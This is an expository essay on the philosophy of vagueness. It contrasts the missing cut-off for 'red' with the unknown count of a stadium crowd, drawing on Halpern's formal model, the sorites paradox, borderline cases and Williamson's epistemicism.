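# Two sources of vagueness: no fixed cut-off for "red", and no exact count of a crowd

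## How does disagreeing about "red" differ from misjudging the size of a crowd?

In the philosophy of language, a word is vague when the limits of what it applies to are unclear. Standard examples are "tall", "bald", "heap" and "red". Some men are clearly tall and others clearly are not, but competent English speakers do not know how to classify some of the men in between, even after measuring them. Greek philosophers were already arguing about such words in the fourth century BC. Most theorists now attribute the unclarity to the words' meanings, while a minority consider it a form of ignorance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025).

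Two people with normal eyesight can look at the same reddish-orange patch in the same light and disagree about whether it is red. People looking across a stadium can also disagree about whether there are at least 10,000 people in it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern discussed both cases in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2004). He observed that writers use the word "vagueness" for both, and he took them to be distinct, though related. He traced the disagreement about red, at least in part, to the lack of any objective notion of what counts as red, and the disagreement about the crowd to the difficulty of estimating its size.

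The word "vague" can cover both cases. Halpern starts from a rough definition on which a term is vague if its use varies both between speakers and within a single speaker. People give different answers about the patch and about the stadium crowd, and the same person may say yes on one occasion and no on another. It would be hard to tell from the answers alone which case they came from.

More information can settle the disagreement about the crowd but may not settle the one about "red". Suppose the pair in the stadium obtain the turnstile figures and find that 9,640 people came in and none have left. If they agree on whom to count, the argument is over, and one of them was wrong. Now suppose the other pair obtain a spectrometer reading of the patch, a full description of the lighting and the formula of the paint. They can accept all of it and still disagree about whether the patch is red,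 and it is hard to say what further measurement either of them should ask for.

The philosopher J. R. G. Williams, in *Vagueness*, draws the same contrast with baldness. Someone who has never seen Jimmy cannot say whether he is bald, but seeing him might settle the question. Harry's hair is thinning, and we remain puzzled about whether he is bald even if we learn the number and distribution of his hairs. Paul Égré (2026) notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that counting is enough to settle whether Mary has 11 siblings but may not be enough to settle whether she has many.

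Some terms make the difference easier to state. A predicate is an expression, such as "is red" or "holds at least 10,000 people", that is true or false of things, and its extension is the set of things it is true of. A cut-off is the exact point on a scale at which a predicate stops applying. "Holds at least 10,000 people" wears its cut-off in its wording, between 9,999 and 10,000, and both disputants know it perfectly well. What they lack is the position of this stadium on the scale. With the patch it is the other way round. They can know its position on the scale of colours as exactly as they like, and no cut-off is in sight. (The everyday noun "crowd" is as vague as "heap". Halpern's predicate is not, because it has a number in it.)

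The notion of an extension fits the stadium better than the patch. Mathematicians ordinarily conceive of a set as definite, meaning that each object is either in it or out of it. The set of stadiums that hold at least 10,000 people at noon today is definite in this way even if nobody counts. Assigning such a set to "red" seems to draw a line that speakers of English never drew. One can reply, as Williams notes, that the extension of "red" is simply the set of red things. That is true, but it describes the set with the same vague word, and it may leave open which of several precise sets is meant.

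Having no cut-off also differs from having one we don't know. Anna Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, imagines that a university has measured the height of every male undergraduate. We first try to separate the tall students from the rest. Then we try to pick out those eligible by height for the university basketball team, which has a sharp requirement, perhaps 183 cm or 184 cm, that we have not learned. We have every student's height in both tasks. In the basketball task, our problem is mostly ignorance of a number we could find out by asking. With "tall" there seems to be no such number, and Mahtani takes this to show that the word is vague.

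### Borderline cases and the heap

The reddish-orange patch is a borderline case of "red", meaning that the predicate neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. A thousand patches arranged from clearly red to clearly yellow, each barely different from the next, form a sorites series. In such a series, the members differ by very small steps along a dimension that bears on whether the predicate applies, such as hue for "red", height for "tall", or number of hairs for "bald". The predicate is true of the first member and false of the last.

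The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", and from a puzzle that historians usually credit to Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school. In three lines:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. If any number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer still makes a heap.
3. Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

The first line looks obviously true and the last obviously false, yet 9,999 applications of the second line lead from one to the other. Each application uses *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to infer B from A together with "if A then B". Few people would want to give up that rule, so the natural response is to reject line 2. In classical logic, however, whoever rejects line 2 must accept that for some number *n*, *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 grains do not. The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts this consequence with an "Ouch!" that JC Beall quotes in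 a review of Sorensen's 2001 book, *Vagueness and Contradiction*.

The same argument causes no such discomfort when applied to the stadium. Its first premise is that a stadium with 80,000 people holds at least 10,000. Its second is that if a stadium with *n* people holds at least 10,000, so does one with *n* − 1. The second premise is false, and anyone can say that it fails at *n* = 10,000, because the departure of one spectator then leaves fewer than 10,000.

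The puzzle returns only with a different predicate, such as "looks as if it holds at least 10,000 people". Nobody in the stands could see the difference that one departure makes, so it is tempting again to accept the premise that one spectator never matters. People may confuse the two cases partly because they estimate a crowd's size from how full the stadium looks, which is vague even though the number of people in it is not.

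### What further inquiry could settle

Sorensen's distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases captures the contrast between Jimmy and Harry. He explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* with the word "obese". If people cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese, his mother can calculate his body mass index, which is his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres. On this test a value above 30 counts as obese, but some boys will still be unclear. She can then turn to a weight-for-height chart, but such charts do not reflect the ratio of fat to muscle or the size of the bones, so doubt may remain. At each stage the boy is a relative borderline case, because one method of inquiry leaves the question open and another could settle it. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle it.

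David Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, illustrates the difference between relative and absolute borderline cases with a judge who sorts documents into the clearly relevant, the clearly irrelevant and a middle pile. Documents that the judge can move out of the middle pile with more work are relative borderline cases of "relevant". Any that remain after the judge has tried every means of deciding are absolute. By this test, the stadium is a relative borderline case because a count settles what is unclear at a glance. The reddish-orange patch looks like an absolute one.

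At first, we can only say that a borderline case looks absolute, because a failure to settle a question so far does not prove that nobody could. Sorensen mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. He also asks where a snake's tail begins. A snake seems to have no distinct parts, but its tail begins where its rib cage ends. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from such cases that inquirers should never dismiss a question on the ground that meaning leaves it open. Few people follow that advice for "heap", but it is a fair warning against declaring a case absolute too soon.

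Stipulating a cut-off for "red" would not settle the disagreement. A paint manufacturer could announce that "red" means any colour beyond a certain point on its chart, and two people who disagree about a patch could then look it up, but they would be answering a new question that uses the same word. Sorensen makes this point with a riddle about whether a man with two heads who loses one has been decapitated. Someone who stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head" has changed the subject and learned nothing about decapitation.

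Calling the patch an absolute borderline case means that no inquiry could settle whether it is red, but there may still be a fact to settle. Sorensen believes that every vague predicate has a sharp cut-off, and that in absolute borderline cases we can never know where it lies. Beall reports that Sorensen counts only these cases as vagueness, whereas Timothy Williamson, another leading defender of hidden cut-offs, tries to explain only ignorance relative to a system of cognition, such as the human one. The distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases is therefore about what inquiry could settle, and leaves open why inquiry fails.

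In a dictionary entry of 1902, which Sorensen quotes, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a proposition vague when there are possible situations about which it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker, on considering them, would have taken the proposition to allow or exclude them. He meant that the uncertainty arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not from "any ignorance of the interpreter". By this definition, the claim about the number of people in the stadium is not vague. A listener may have no idea how many people are present, but the speaker's habits with number words are settled, and they allow 10,000 and exclude 9,999. Somebody who calls a tomato red, however, may have no settled habit that covers the reddish-orange patch.

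Later definitions also exclude the crowd case. Paul Grice, whom Lanius quotes, called an expression vague if there are cases in which one does not know whether to apply it and one's not knowing "is not due to ignorance of the facts". The stadium is therefore not an example of vagueness in Peirce's or Grice's usage, and "two sources of vagueness" makes sense only in the wider usage that Halpern adopts. Égré also allows a broad sense, in which an estimate is vague if it results from imprecise measurement, before he narrows the topic to the meanings of words. The source of the uncertainty matters more here than the choice of usage. Uncertainty is semantic if it arises because meaning fixes no cut-off, and epistemic if it arises because people do not know a fact, such as a count.

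Even careful writers have confused the two kinds of vagueness. In *Vagueness* (1923), Bertrand Russell began with a problem of meaning. He argued that colours form a continuum, so we hesitate to call some shades red even though we know what the word means, because the extent of its application is "essentially doubtful". Later he described two glasses of water that look the same, one wholesome and the other full of typhoid bacilli. He inferred that knowledge from the senses is vague and that its vagueness "infects" every word with a sensory element in its definition. But the glasses are like the stadium crowd, because there is a fact that we can't tell by looking. A microscope can reveal which glass is dangerous, but it can't settle whether a borderline patch of colour is red.

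### Ambiguity and generality

Vagueness is easily confused with ambiguity and generality. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. For example, "child" can mean "offspring" or "young offspring", and a speaker can say which he meant, but he cannot make it mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. A general word covers many different things, as "red" covers scarlet and crimson, but a general term can be completely precise. "Holds at least 10,000 people" is not vague, though it is general enough to be true of a stadium with 10,000 spectators and of one with 80,000.

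Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses invented predicates of numbers to distinguish vagueness, ambiguity and generality. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The word's meaning is then too incomplete to settle whether 14 is nice, so Fine counts it as vague. If "nice" had two rival definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it would be ambiguous, and if it just meant "above 15", it would be merely general. Égré instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing meanings are very close, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Russell defined a representation as vague when it stands in a one-many relation to what it represents. Williamson objected that this definition also counts general terms as vague, and *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* sets out to rebut that objection.

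### Three accounts of the patch

Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about what happens when two people argue over the reddish-orange patch. Epistemicists such as Sorensen and Williamson hold that "red" has a sharp cut-off and that one of the two people is right, though nobody can know which. Supervaluationists such as Fine hold that "the patch is red" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some admissible ways of making "red" precise and false on others. Degree theorists hold that the sentence has a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

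Supervaluationists, degree theorists and epistemicists agree about the stadium crowd. Once the people arguing over its size have settled whom to count, there is only one admissible way to understand "at least 10,000", so a supervaluationist will call the claim plainly true or plainly false, and a degree theorist will give it the value 1 or 0. An epistemicist will also say that it is true or false, and add that we could find out which. The theorists disagree over whether "red" has a cut-off at all, as "at least 10,000" does. For the epistemicist it does, and the closest comparison is with the basketball team's height requirement, although there is nobody who could tell us where the cut-off for "red" is.

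## How can a formal model keep the two sources apart?

The number of people in a stadium is a fact about the stadium, but the cut-off for "red" may depend on who is judging. Halpern's model therefore divides every possible situation into an objective part, which is the same for everyone, and a subjective part for each person who judges it.

The division comes from a puzzle about taste. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, yet anybody can tell a cup with 1,000 grains from a cup with none. So "tastes the same as" seems intransitive, because it links each cup to the next but not the first to the last. Halpern explains this with a robot that has a sensor for sweetness. The sensor's reading rises by one for every ten grains and can be off by a few grains. To allow for this error, the robot reports that two cups are equally sweet whenever their readings differ by no more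 than one. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains produce readings of 0, 1 and 2, so the robot reports that the 15-grain cup is as sweet as either of the others, but that the 25-grain cup is sweeter than the 5-grain cup. The reports are intransitive because of the rule that turns readings into answers, even though having the same reading is a transitive relation.

### Worlds and judges

Halpern calls the judges agents. With *n* agents, a world is a list (*o*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). Here *o* is the objective state, such as the number of people in the stadium or the colour of the patch, and each *s*ᵢ is the subjective state of agent *i*. Her subjective state includes her perceptions and anything else about her that determines what she reports, such as her cut-off for "red" or the group she compares a man with when deciding whether he is thin.

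A vagueness structure consists of a set *W* of such worlds and two further items for each agent:

- The plausible set *P*ᵢ contains the worlds that agent *i* considers plausible at the outset, before she learns whatever put her in her present state. In terms of probability, these are the worlds whose prior probability, for her, exceeds some small threshold.
- The interpretation πᵢ assigns to each basic proposition the set of worlds in which it is true by agent *i*'s standards. A world belongs to πᵢ(Red) if *i* would count the patch as red on learning the objective state.

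Logics of knowledge and belief normally use one interpretation for all agents. Halpern gives each agent her own because he takes the truth of "sweet" or "red" to depend partly on who is judging. Whether a world belongs to πᵢ(Red) may depend on *o* and *s*ᵢ but never on another agent's state, so Bob's cut-off doesn't affect whether the patch is red by Ann's standards.

A proposition *p* is objective if its truth depends only on *o* and all agents interpret it the same way, so that πᵢ(*p*) = πⱼ(*p*) for any two agents *i* and *j*. Halpern's example is Crowd(*n*), which is true if there are at least *n* people in the stadium. He assumes that everyone has agreed how to count people, including whether a pregnant woman counts as one or two and when that changes if she goes into labour.

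In this model, a sentence is always true or false in a world according to an agent. "The patch is red" can be true according to Ann and false according to Bob in the same world, but for each agent it is either true or false. Halpern leaves out degrees of truth, partly because "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise claim.

### What an agent reports and what is definite

Two operators connect these parts. *R*ᵢ φ means "agent *i* reports φ". It is true in a world *w* if φ is true according to *i* in every world in *P*ᵢ where *i* has the same subjective state as in *w*. The agent cannot tell these worlds apart, so if φ is true in some and false in others, she reports neither φ nor not-φ. At least one such world must exist, since otherwise she would report everything, including contradictions. One of Halpern's axioms rules out reporting contradictions, although his definition of a structure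 requires only that *P*ᵢ not be empty.

*D*ᵢ φ means "according to agent *i*, φ is definitely the case". It is true in *w* if φ is true according to *i* in every world with the same objective state as *w*, though the agents' states may vary. To evaluate *R*ᵢ, we instead hold agent *i*'s state fixed and let the rest of the world vary.

The difference between the crowd and the patch now follows from the definitions. The truth of Crowd(10,000) depends only on the objective state. If it is true in *w*, it is true in every world with the same number of people, so *D*ᵢ Crowd(10,000) holds. Likewise, if it is false in *w*, *D*ᵢ not-Crowd(10,000) holds. One or the other therefore holds for every agent, even if nobody has counted. Red also depends on *s*ᵢ. If agent *i* would call a patch of this colour red in some of her possible states and not in others, neither *D*ᵢ Red nor *D*ᵢ not-Red holds. Halpern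 places the borderline cases between "definitely red" and "definitely not red", since his two-valued logic leaves no gap between "red" and "not red".

Halpern gives a system of axioms and rules that proves exactly the formulas true in all vagueness structures. He also shows that deciding whether a formula is one of them is PSPACE-complete, which means it is roughly as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. The system lacks one familiar principle. If the patch is definitely red according to Bob, it does not follow that the patch is red according to Ann.

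### Ann and Bob

Let Ann be agent 1 and Bob agent 2. They look at a patch at position 50 on a scale that runs from clear yellow at 0 to clear red at 100, and both know its position. Ann counts a patch as red from 48 upwards, and Bob from 52. Each agent's subjective state records the position the agent sees and the agent's cut-off. The actual world is therefore (50, (50, 48), (50, 52)).

Later they look at a stadium with 10,300 people in it. Ann estimates 11,200 and allows for an error of up to 1,000, while Bob estimates 9,500 and allows for an error of up to 200. A world now consists of the true number and the two estimates, and the actual world is (10,300, 11,200, 9,500). The plausible sets represent the allowances for error. *P*₁ contains the worlds in which Ann's estimate is within 1,000 of the true number, and *P*₂ contains those in which Bob's is within 200.

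| | Positions or numbers left open | Report | Is the true one among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann on the patch | 50 | red | yes |
| Bob on the patch | 50 | not red | yes |
| Ann on the stadium | 10,200 to 12,200 | at least 10,000 | yes |
| Bob on the stadium | 9,300 to 9,700 | fewer than 10,000 | no |

Bob's estimate of the crowd is better than Ann's, since he is 800 out and she is 900 out. He goes wrong because he trusts it too much. If he allowed for an error of 800 or more, the true number would be among those he leaves open, and he would report neither "at least 10,000" nor "fewer than 10,000". With an allowance between 500 and 799, he would also report neither, because his range would reach 10,000, but he would still rule out the true number. In all these cases, *D*₂ Crowd(10,000) is true. This means that, according to Bob, it is definitely the case that the stadium holds at least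 10,000 people, in the sense that the objective state settles it and he interprets the sentence as everyone else does.

Whether the patch is definitely red or definitely not red for an agent depends on how far that agent's cut-off can move. Suppose Ann's cut-off drifts between 45 and 55 with her mood and the colours she has just seen. Then *D*₁ Red is true of patches from 55 upwards, *D*₁ not-Red is true of patches below 45, and neither is true of the patch at 50, although Ann currently reports that it is red. Now suppose instead that Ann's cut-off is 48 in every world in *W*, and Bob's is 52 in every one. Then *D*₁ Red and *D*₂ not-Red are both true of the patch at 50, so the agents disagree even though neither has a borderline case. A proposition can therefore be definite, one way or the other, for each agent without being objective, because objectivity also requires the agents to share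 an interpretation.

### When a conflict shows that somebody has ruled out the truth

Bob's error illustrates the general result that if two agents give conflicting reports on an objective proposition *p*, at least one of them has ruled out the actual world as implausible.

1. Suppose that in the actual world *w* Ann reports *p* and Bob reports not-*p*, and that *w* belongs to both *P*₁ and *P*₂.
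2. Ann obviously has the same subjective state in *w* as in *w*, so *w* is among the worlds in which *p* must be true for her to report it. Hence *p* is true in *w* according to Ann.
3. For the same reason, *p* is false in *w* according to Bob.
4. But *p* is objective, so Ann and Bob interpret it alike, and it cannot be true in *w* according to one and false according to the other. Hence *w* is missing from *P*₁ or from *P*₂.

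If Red replaces *p*, the argument stops at line 3. The patch is red according to Ann and not red according to Bob, without contradiction, because their interpretations differ. Both can even treat every world in *W* as plausible.

The result does not show which agent has ruled out the actual world, and an agent who has ruled it out can still be right about the crowd. Had Ann estimated 13,000, her range of 12,000 to 14,000 would have excluded the true figure, but her report of at least 10,000 would have been correct. A false report on an objective proposition, however, always means that the agent has ruled out the actual world. The argument also applies to one person at two different times. If Ann says on Monday that the stadium held at least 10,000 people at noon on Sunday, and denies it on Tuesday, she has excluded the true number on at least one of those days. If she calls the patch red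 on Monday and not red on Tuesday, the only change may be in her cut-off.

We cannot tell from Ann and Bob's reports alone which explanation is correct. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, add agent-relative interpretations to a logic of probabilistic belief. In one of their examples, a person sees a car that is red by his own standard, and somebody else may or may not realise that his standard differs from hers. They prove that their language can describe with a shared interpretation anything it can describe with differing ones. The proof makes a copy of every state for each agent. The basic propositions have the truth values Ann would give them in her copy and the values Bob would give them in his, and each agent is certain of being in his or her own copy. In the case of the patch, this construction turns a difference about what counts as red into a difference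 about which state is actual.

Halpern and Kets's language has no operator like *D*, and adding one breaks the equivalence. *D*₁ Red and *D*₂ not-Red can both be true, but only if Ann and Bob interpret "red" differently, because under a shared interpretation the patch would have to be both red and not red in the actual world. But nobody can observe *D* in a single conversation, because its truth depends on how Ann would judge the same patch in all her other possible states. An observer would have to keep the patch fixed and ask her many times.

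Restrictions on what the agents believe can also expose a difference of interpretation. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to a statement. (Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) Halpern and Kets point out that they can if they interpret the statement differently. Like the result about conflicting reports, this argument rules out one way beliefs about the facts could differ, so any remaining disagreement must come from what the agents take the words to mean.

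### One grain at a time

Halpern uses the same structures to answer the sorites paradox. Like most writers, he rejects the premise that if *n* grains make a heap, so do *n* − 1. Rejecting it normally commits a writer to a number at which heaps begin. Halpern denies that he is committed to one, because he does not believe there is an objective set of grain counts that make a heap. He thinks whether a pile is a heap depends on both its number of grains and the state of the person looking at it.

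He imagines someone removing grains one by one from a pile of a million and asking an agent after each removal, "Is this a heap?" The objective state includes the number of grains, and the subjective state includes how many times she has been asked. She says yes when there are a million grains and no when there is one.

Halpern states the premise as a claim about change: if the agent reports a heap, she will still report a heap after someone removes one grain. In dynamic logic, which deals with the effects of actions, this is *R*(Heap) → [remove 1 grain] *R*(Heap). A simpler version uses *S*(*n*) for "if the pile has *n* grains, the agent reports a heap" and claims that *S*(*n*) always implies *S*(*n* − 1). Halpern avoids it because it is false for an uninteresting reason. When the pile has one grain, *S*(2) is true simply because the pile does not have two grains, and *S*(1) is false. The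 claim about change is also false, because an agent who keeps answering must change her answer somewhere between a million grains and one. Where she changes it depends on her state and may differ the next time.

Halpern considers the possibility that people accept the premise so readily because it is almost always true. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a premise about a precise predicate can fail just as rarely and deceive nobody. Halpern gives an example in a 2009 corrigendum to the version of his paper in *The Review of Symbolic Logic*: a pile with more than one grain still has more than one after losing a grain. This fails only for a pile of two, as anyone can tell. Halpern prefers to think that people take the premise about heaps to be about the first time somebody asks them. Someone who has just decided that a pile is a heap will hardly change her mind over one grain. On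 that reading the premise may well be true, but it does not lead to the paradox, because it does not cover an agent's answer to the five-hundredth question. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology, and Halpern offers no experiment to support it.

Halpern claims to have answered three questions that the philosopher Delia Graff posed to anyone who rejects the premise. She asked whether there is a sharp boundary, why we cannot find it, and why the premise attracts us. On the first question, he answers that there is no *n* at which an agent will always say "heap" to *n* grains and "not a heap" to *n* − 1. But if the agent's state stays fixed and only the number of grains changes, her interpretation of "heap" does have a sharp boundary, just as Ann's "red" begins at exactly 48. Halpern could let her answer "I am not prepared to say", and he describes how to add this to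 the logic, but he concedes that one can then ask at what point she first gives that answer. So he has replaced a single cut-off for everyone with many cut-offs, one for each agent in each state. This helps if the worry was about a boundary that all speakers share, but not if one doubts that a speaker has an exact boundary even for a moment.

Bob would behave in much the same way if spectators left the stadium one by one and he had to keep judging by eye whether 10,000 remained. He would switch from yes to no at some point that depended on his state. But Crowd(10,000) becomes false when the number of spectators drops from 10,000 to 9,999, whatever Bob's state.

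### Signs of vagueness that also fit the crowd

Halpern calls both cases vagueness, and one of his formal signs of vagueness fits both. He suggests that a hallmark of vagueness is that φ can be true while *D*ᵢ*R*ᵢ φ is false, meaning that the objective state does not guarantee that agent *i* reports φ. This happens with the stadium, which holds more than 10,000 people although Bob reports that it does not.

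In *Vagueness and Introspection*, Bonnay and Égré give an example of the same thing with an objective property. A person looks from a distance at pens of various lengths and says which ones will fit in a box. Pens up to length 4 fit, and her estimates can be off by one unit in either direction. "Definitely fits" is equivalent to "fits", because the length of the pen settles the matter. But the objective state guarantees a report of "fits" only for pens up to length 2. A pen of length 3 can look like a 4, and she won't report that a pen fits if it looks like a 4, because it might be a 5. Pens of length 3 and 4 therefore show Halpern's hallmark, although measuring them would remove all doubt. The combination *DR* measures how reliable a person's reports are, and reports can be unreliable with or without a clear cut-off.

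Conflicting reports are no better as a sign of a missing cut-off, because they can arise in two ways in Halpern's structures, one for each source of vagueness. An agent may rule out the actual world, which is a mistake about the facts and so an epistemic matter. Agents may also have different interpretations, and these agents may have all the facts right. Halpern overlooks this second way when he writes that if all agents treat every world as plausible, it is "impossible for agents to give conflicting reports". That is correct for the crowd but not for the patch, where Ann and Bob can treat every world as plausible and still give opposite answers because their interpretations differ.

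### A sorites series of crowds judged by eye

Varying reports fit both cases, so the sorites might provide a better test. Égré notes that theorists often characterise vague terms by how prone they are to sorites reasoning. A test based on people's answers would require a series of cases that differ by small steps, where people agree at both ends, answers vary in between, and nobody is inclined to draw a line at any point.

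"Holds at least 10,000 people" seems to pass this test if people judge by eye. If they were shown a row of stadiums holding 80,000 people, 79,999, and so on down to one, everybody would say yes to the first and no to the last. Somewhere in between, they would begin to disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Nobody would see a difference between neighbouring stadiums, so nobody would be inclined to say yes to one and no to the next, and nobody could point to the place where the answers change. The answers would follow the same pattern as answers about a row of patches from red to yellow, even though everyone knows that this predicate has a cut-off at 10,000.

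The test needs a further condition, and a natural one is that the judges' answers must still vary when they know where each case lies on the scale. Judges given turnstile figures would stop disagreeing about the stadiums, but judges given spectrometer readings would still disagree to some extent about the patches.

In Halpern's structures, an agent knows the objective state if all the plausible worlds that share her subjective state also share the actual objective state. Agents who know the objective state always agree on an objective proposition, because it has the same truth value in every world that any of them considers possible. They can still disagree on Red, because each answers by her own standard.

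The second, less welcome consequence is that an informed agent never hesitates. Once *o* and *s*ᵢ are fixed, πᵢ(Red) is fixed too, so she must report either that the patch is red or that it is not. Real speakers often know all about a reddish-orange patch and still do not know whether to call it red. Halpern can represent their hesitation only by adding "I am not prepared to say" to the possible answers.

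The requirement of full information excludes the crowd, but a test modelled on the sorites may also exclude some expressions that are vague. Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, gives the example "has few children", said of academics. An academic with one child has few children and an academic with five does not, and it is unclear where the line falls. But the steps are too large to produce a paradox, since hardly anyone feels compelled to accept that if an academic with two children has few, then so does an academic with three. The predicate meets the requirement of full information, because everyone can know the number of children and still be unsure whether it is few, so only the requirement of small steps could exclude it.

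Weatherson concludes that we should define vagueness without the sorites, as indeterminacy in what an expression denotes, and leave open whether the indeterminacy is semantic or epistemic. This gives the right result for "few children" and for "at least 10,000", but Weatherson discusses a problem with it. Someone could introduce the word "child\*" by stipulating that it applies to everyone under sixteen and to nobody aged eighteen or over, and say nothing about the ages between. The word is indeterminate for people of sixteen and seventeen, but many philosophers would not call it vague, because the unclear cases begin and end at exact ages. The requirement of small steps excludes "child\*", and the requirement of full information excludes the crowd. We need only the requirement of full information to separate a missing cut-off from an unknown count.

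### Vagueness and dependence on context

Full information about the objective state still does not isolate vagueness. Suppose Ann and Bob are buying wine, and Ann has set a limit of 48 euros on what to pay and Bob a limit of 52. Each considers whether a 50-euro bottle costs at least as much as "my limit". Ann says it does and Bob says it does not. If their limits are part of their subjective states, every formula about the bottle has the same truth value as the corresponding formula about the patch. If the limits can also change from day to day, neither *D* nor *D*-not need hold. But nothing here is vague, because the limits are exact and both people know them. Ann and Bob do not even disagree, since "my limit" refers to a different sum when each of them says it.

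Halpern's structures separate propositions that depend on the judge from propositions that do not. The first group includes both vague predicates and precise expressions whose reference shifts with the speaker. Halpern and Kets call a term vague if its meaning is unclear and ambiguous if it can have several meanings. However, they use agent-relative interpretations to model ambiguity, and note that Halpern had used the same device for vagueness.

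Some philosophers would not regard this as a defect. Halpern places his approach closest to theories on which the truth of a vague sentence depends on context, and he singles out the work of Diana Raffman. She observed that a person who judges neighbouring colour patches in pairs will probably put both members of each pair in the same category, but may classify the same patch differently when its partner changes. *Contextualist theories of vagueness* describes the idea that vagueness is a form of context sensitivity as one of the most influential recent ideas in the field, but adds that many philosophers remain sceptical. The wine example gives them some reason for doubt, because anyone who treats "red" like "my limit" has to explain why Ann and Bob feel that they contradict each other about the patch but not about the price.

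The structures also cannot express the difference between a limit that an agent knows and one that she does not. Ann knows her limit for wine, but she would be surprised to learn that her cut-off for "red" was exactly 48. In Halpern's model, her cut-off is part of her subjective state, which is the same in all the worlds she cannot tell apart. The model therefore treats her as if she were fully aware of her cut-off. Halpern acknowledges that he gives agents perfect introspection and unlimited logical ability, which he calls strong requirements, but he says that very little in his treatment of vagueness depends on them.

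An epistemicist would instead put the cut-off for "red" in the objective state *o*, together with the position of the patch. Red is then an objective proposition, like Crowd(10,000). Halpern rejects this option, but his proof about conflicting reports applies to it unchanged. Ann and Bob both know that the patch is at 50, so at least one of them must have ruled out the true cut-off, just as Bob ruled out the true number of people in the stadium.

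## Could both cases be ignorance of a fact?

Epistemicists hold that "red" has a sharp cut-off that we cannot know. Timothy Williamson gives the best-known defence of this view in the paper *Inexact Knowledge* (1992) and in chapter 8 of the book *Vagueness* (1994). In both, he describes someone who looks at a crowd and does not know how many people are in it. She understands number words but cannot count that well by eye. Williamson then argues that we are ignorant about borderline cases of "red" for much the same reason.

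*Brute Ignorance* gives a version of the example with smaller numbers. Aron glances round a theatre and estimates that it holds 100 people. He may have missed some and counted others twice, so he does not know exactly how many people are there. But he knows that the number lies within some range. He can tell, for instance, that it is not 10 or 1,000.

Suppose that the theatre holds exactly 100 people and that Aron believes it does not hold exactly 99. He is right, but Williamson denies that he knows it, because Aron could easily have held the same belief in a theatre with 99 people, where it would have been false. Williamson's general principle, which epistemologists call safety, is that we know something only if our belief could not easily have been false. A belief's margin for error is the range of nearby cases in which it must also be true to count as knowledge. If Aron's margin is five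 people, then in a theatre of 100 he can know that there are at least 95 people, but not that there are at least 96.

### From the size of a crowd to the meaning of a word

People who know the exact colour of a patch have no margin of this sort to worry about, but they can still be unsure whether it is red. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson therefore separates two ways a true utterance of "Jack is bald" could have been false. Jack could have had more hair, or speakers could have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it stood for a slightly more demanding property, which he calls being bald\*. In the second case, the sentence would be false even though Jack had exactly as much hair as he does now. Most writers on safety consider only differences in the world, but Williamson proposes that differences in meaning are what block our knowledge of borderline cases.

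If the cut-off for "red" in English is 49 on a scale from 0 (clear yellow) to 100 (clear red), then a patch at 50 is red. But if people had used the word a little more strictly, in ways that none of them would have noticed, the cut-off would have been 51. Someone who says "That patch is red" of the patch at 50 speaks the truth, but she could easily have said the same words falsely, so she does not know that it is red. She can know that a patch at 90 is red, because every cut-off that usage might easily have produced is well below 90. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* states the general condition that we can know what a sentence expresses only if the sentence is true under every interpretation it could easily have had.

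The number of people in the theatre could easily have been different, and so could the meaning of "red". In some borderline cases, only the meaning could have been different. Williamson supposes that 17 is a borderline case of "small", as applied to whole numbers. The number 17 could not have been larger or smaller. If it is small, it is necessarily small, so only a change in how people use "small" could have made the sentence "17 is small" false.

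The synonyms "furze" and "gorse" provide a stranger example. Both name the same shrub, and both are slightly vague because it is unclear when the plant first evolved. Speakers might easily have used one of the names a little more liberally, so that it covered slightly earlier specimens. Williamson concludes that "All and only furze is furze" seems definitely true but "All and only furze is gorse" does not, even though the two sentences mean the same thing. If that is right, whether something is definitely so depends partly on the words we use to describe it.

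### Why believe that there is a cut-off?

Margins for error explain why we cannot know a cut-off only if there is one to know. Williamson relies on bivalence, the principle that if someone's utterance says that something is the case, then it is either true or false. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out the argument using Williamson's own example, "TW is thin", where TW is Williamson himself. The sentence is either true or false. We know neither that TW is thin nor that he is not, so there is something we do not know. Dorr observes that Williamson expects his opponents to reject bivalence and does not consider that they might deny that we lack this knowledge.

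The argument for bivalence starts from the principle that "The patch is red" is true if and only if the patch is red, and false if and only if the patch is not red. Suppose that the sentence is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the patch is not red. Since it is not false, it is not the case that the patch is not red. That is a contradiction, so the sentence must be true or false.

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, gives two replies. The first is that people who believe borderline sentences lack a truth value can accept the "if and only if" in a weak sense, on which "The patch is red" and "'The patch is red' is true" are always true together but need not match otherwise. For a borderline patch, they can call the second sentence false and the first neither true nor false. They can then no longer infer that the patch is not red from the first sentence's not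 being true, so the contradiction disappears. Wright prefers the second reply, that it is a mistake to think of borderline cases as lacking a truth value. He thinks it is unsettled whether the patch is red, which is consistent with its being red and with its not being red. On this view, one never makes the supposition that leads to the contradiction.

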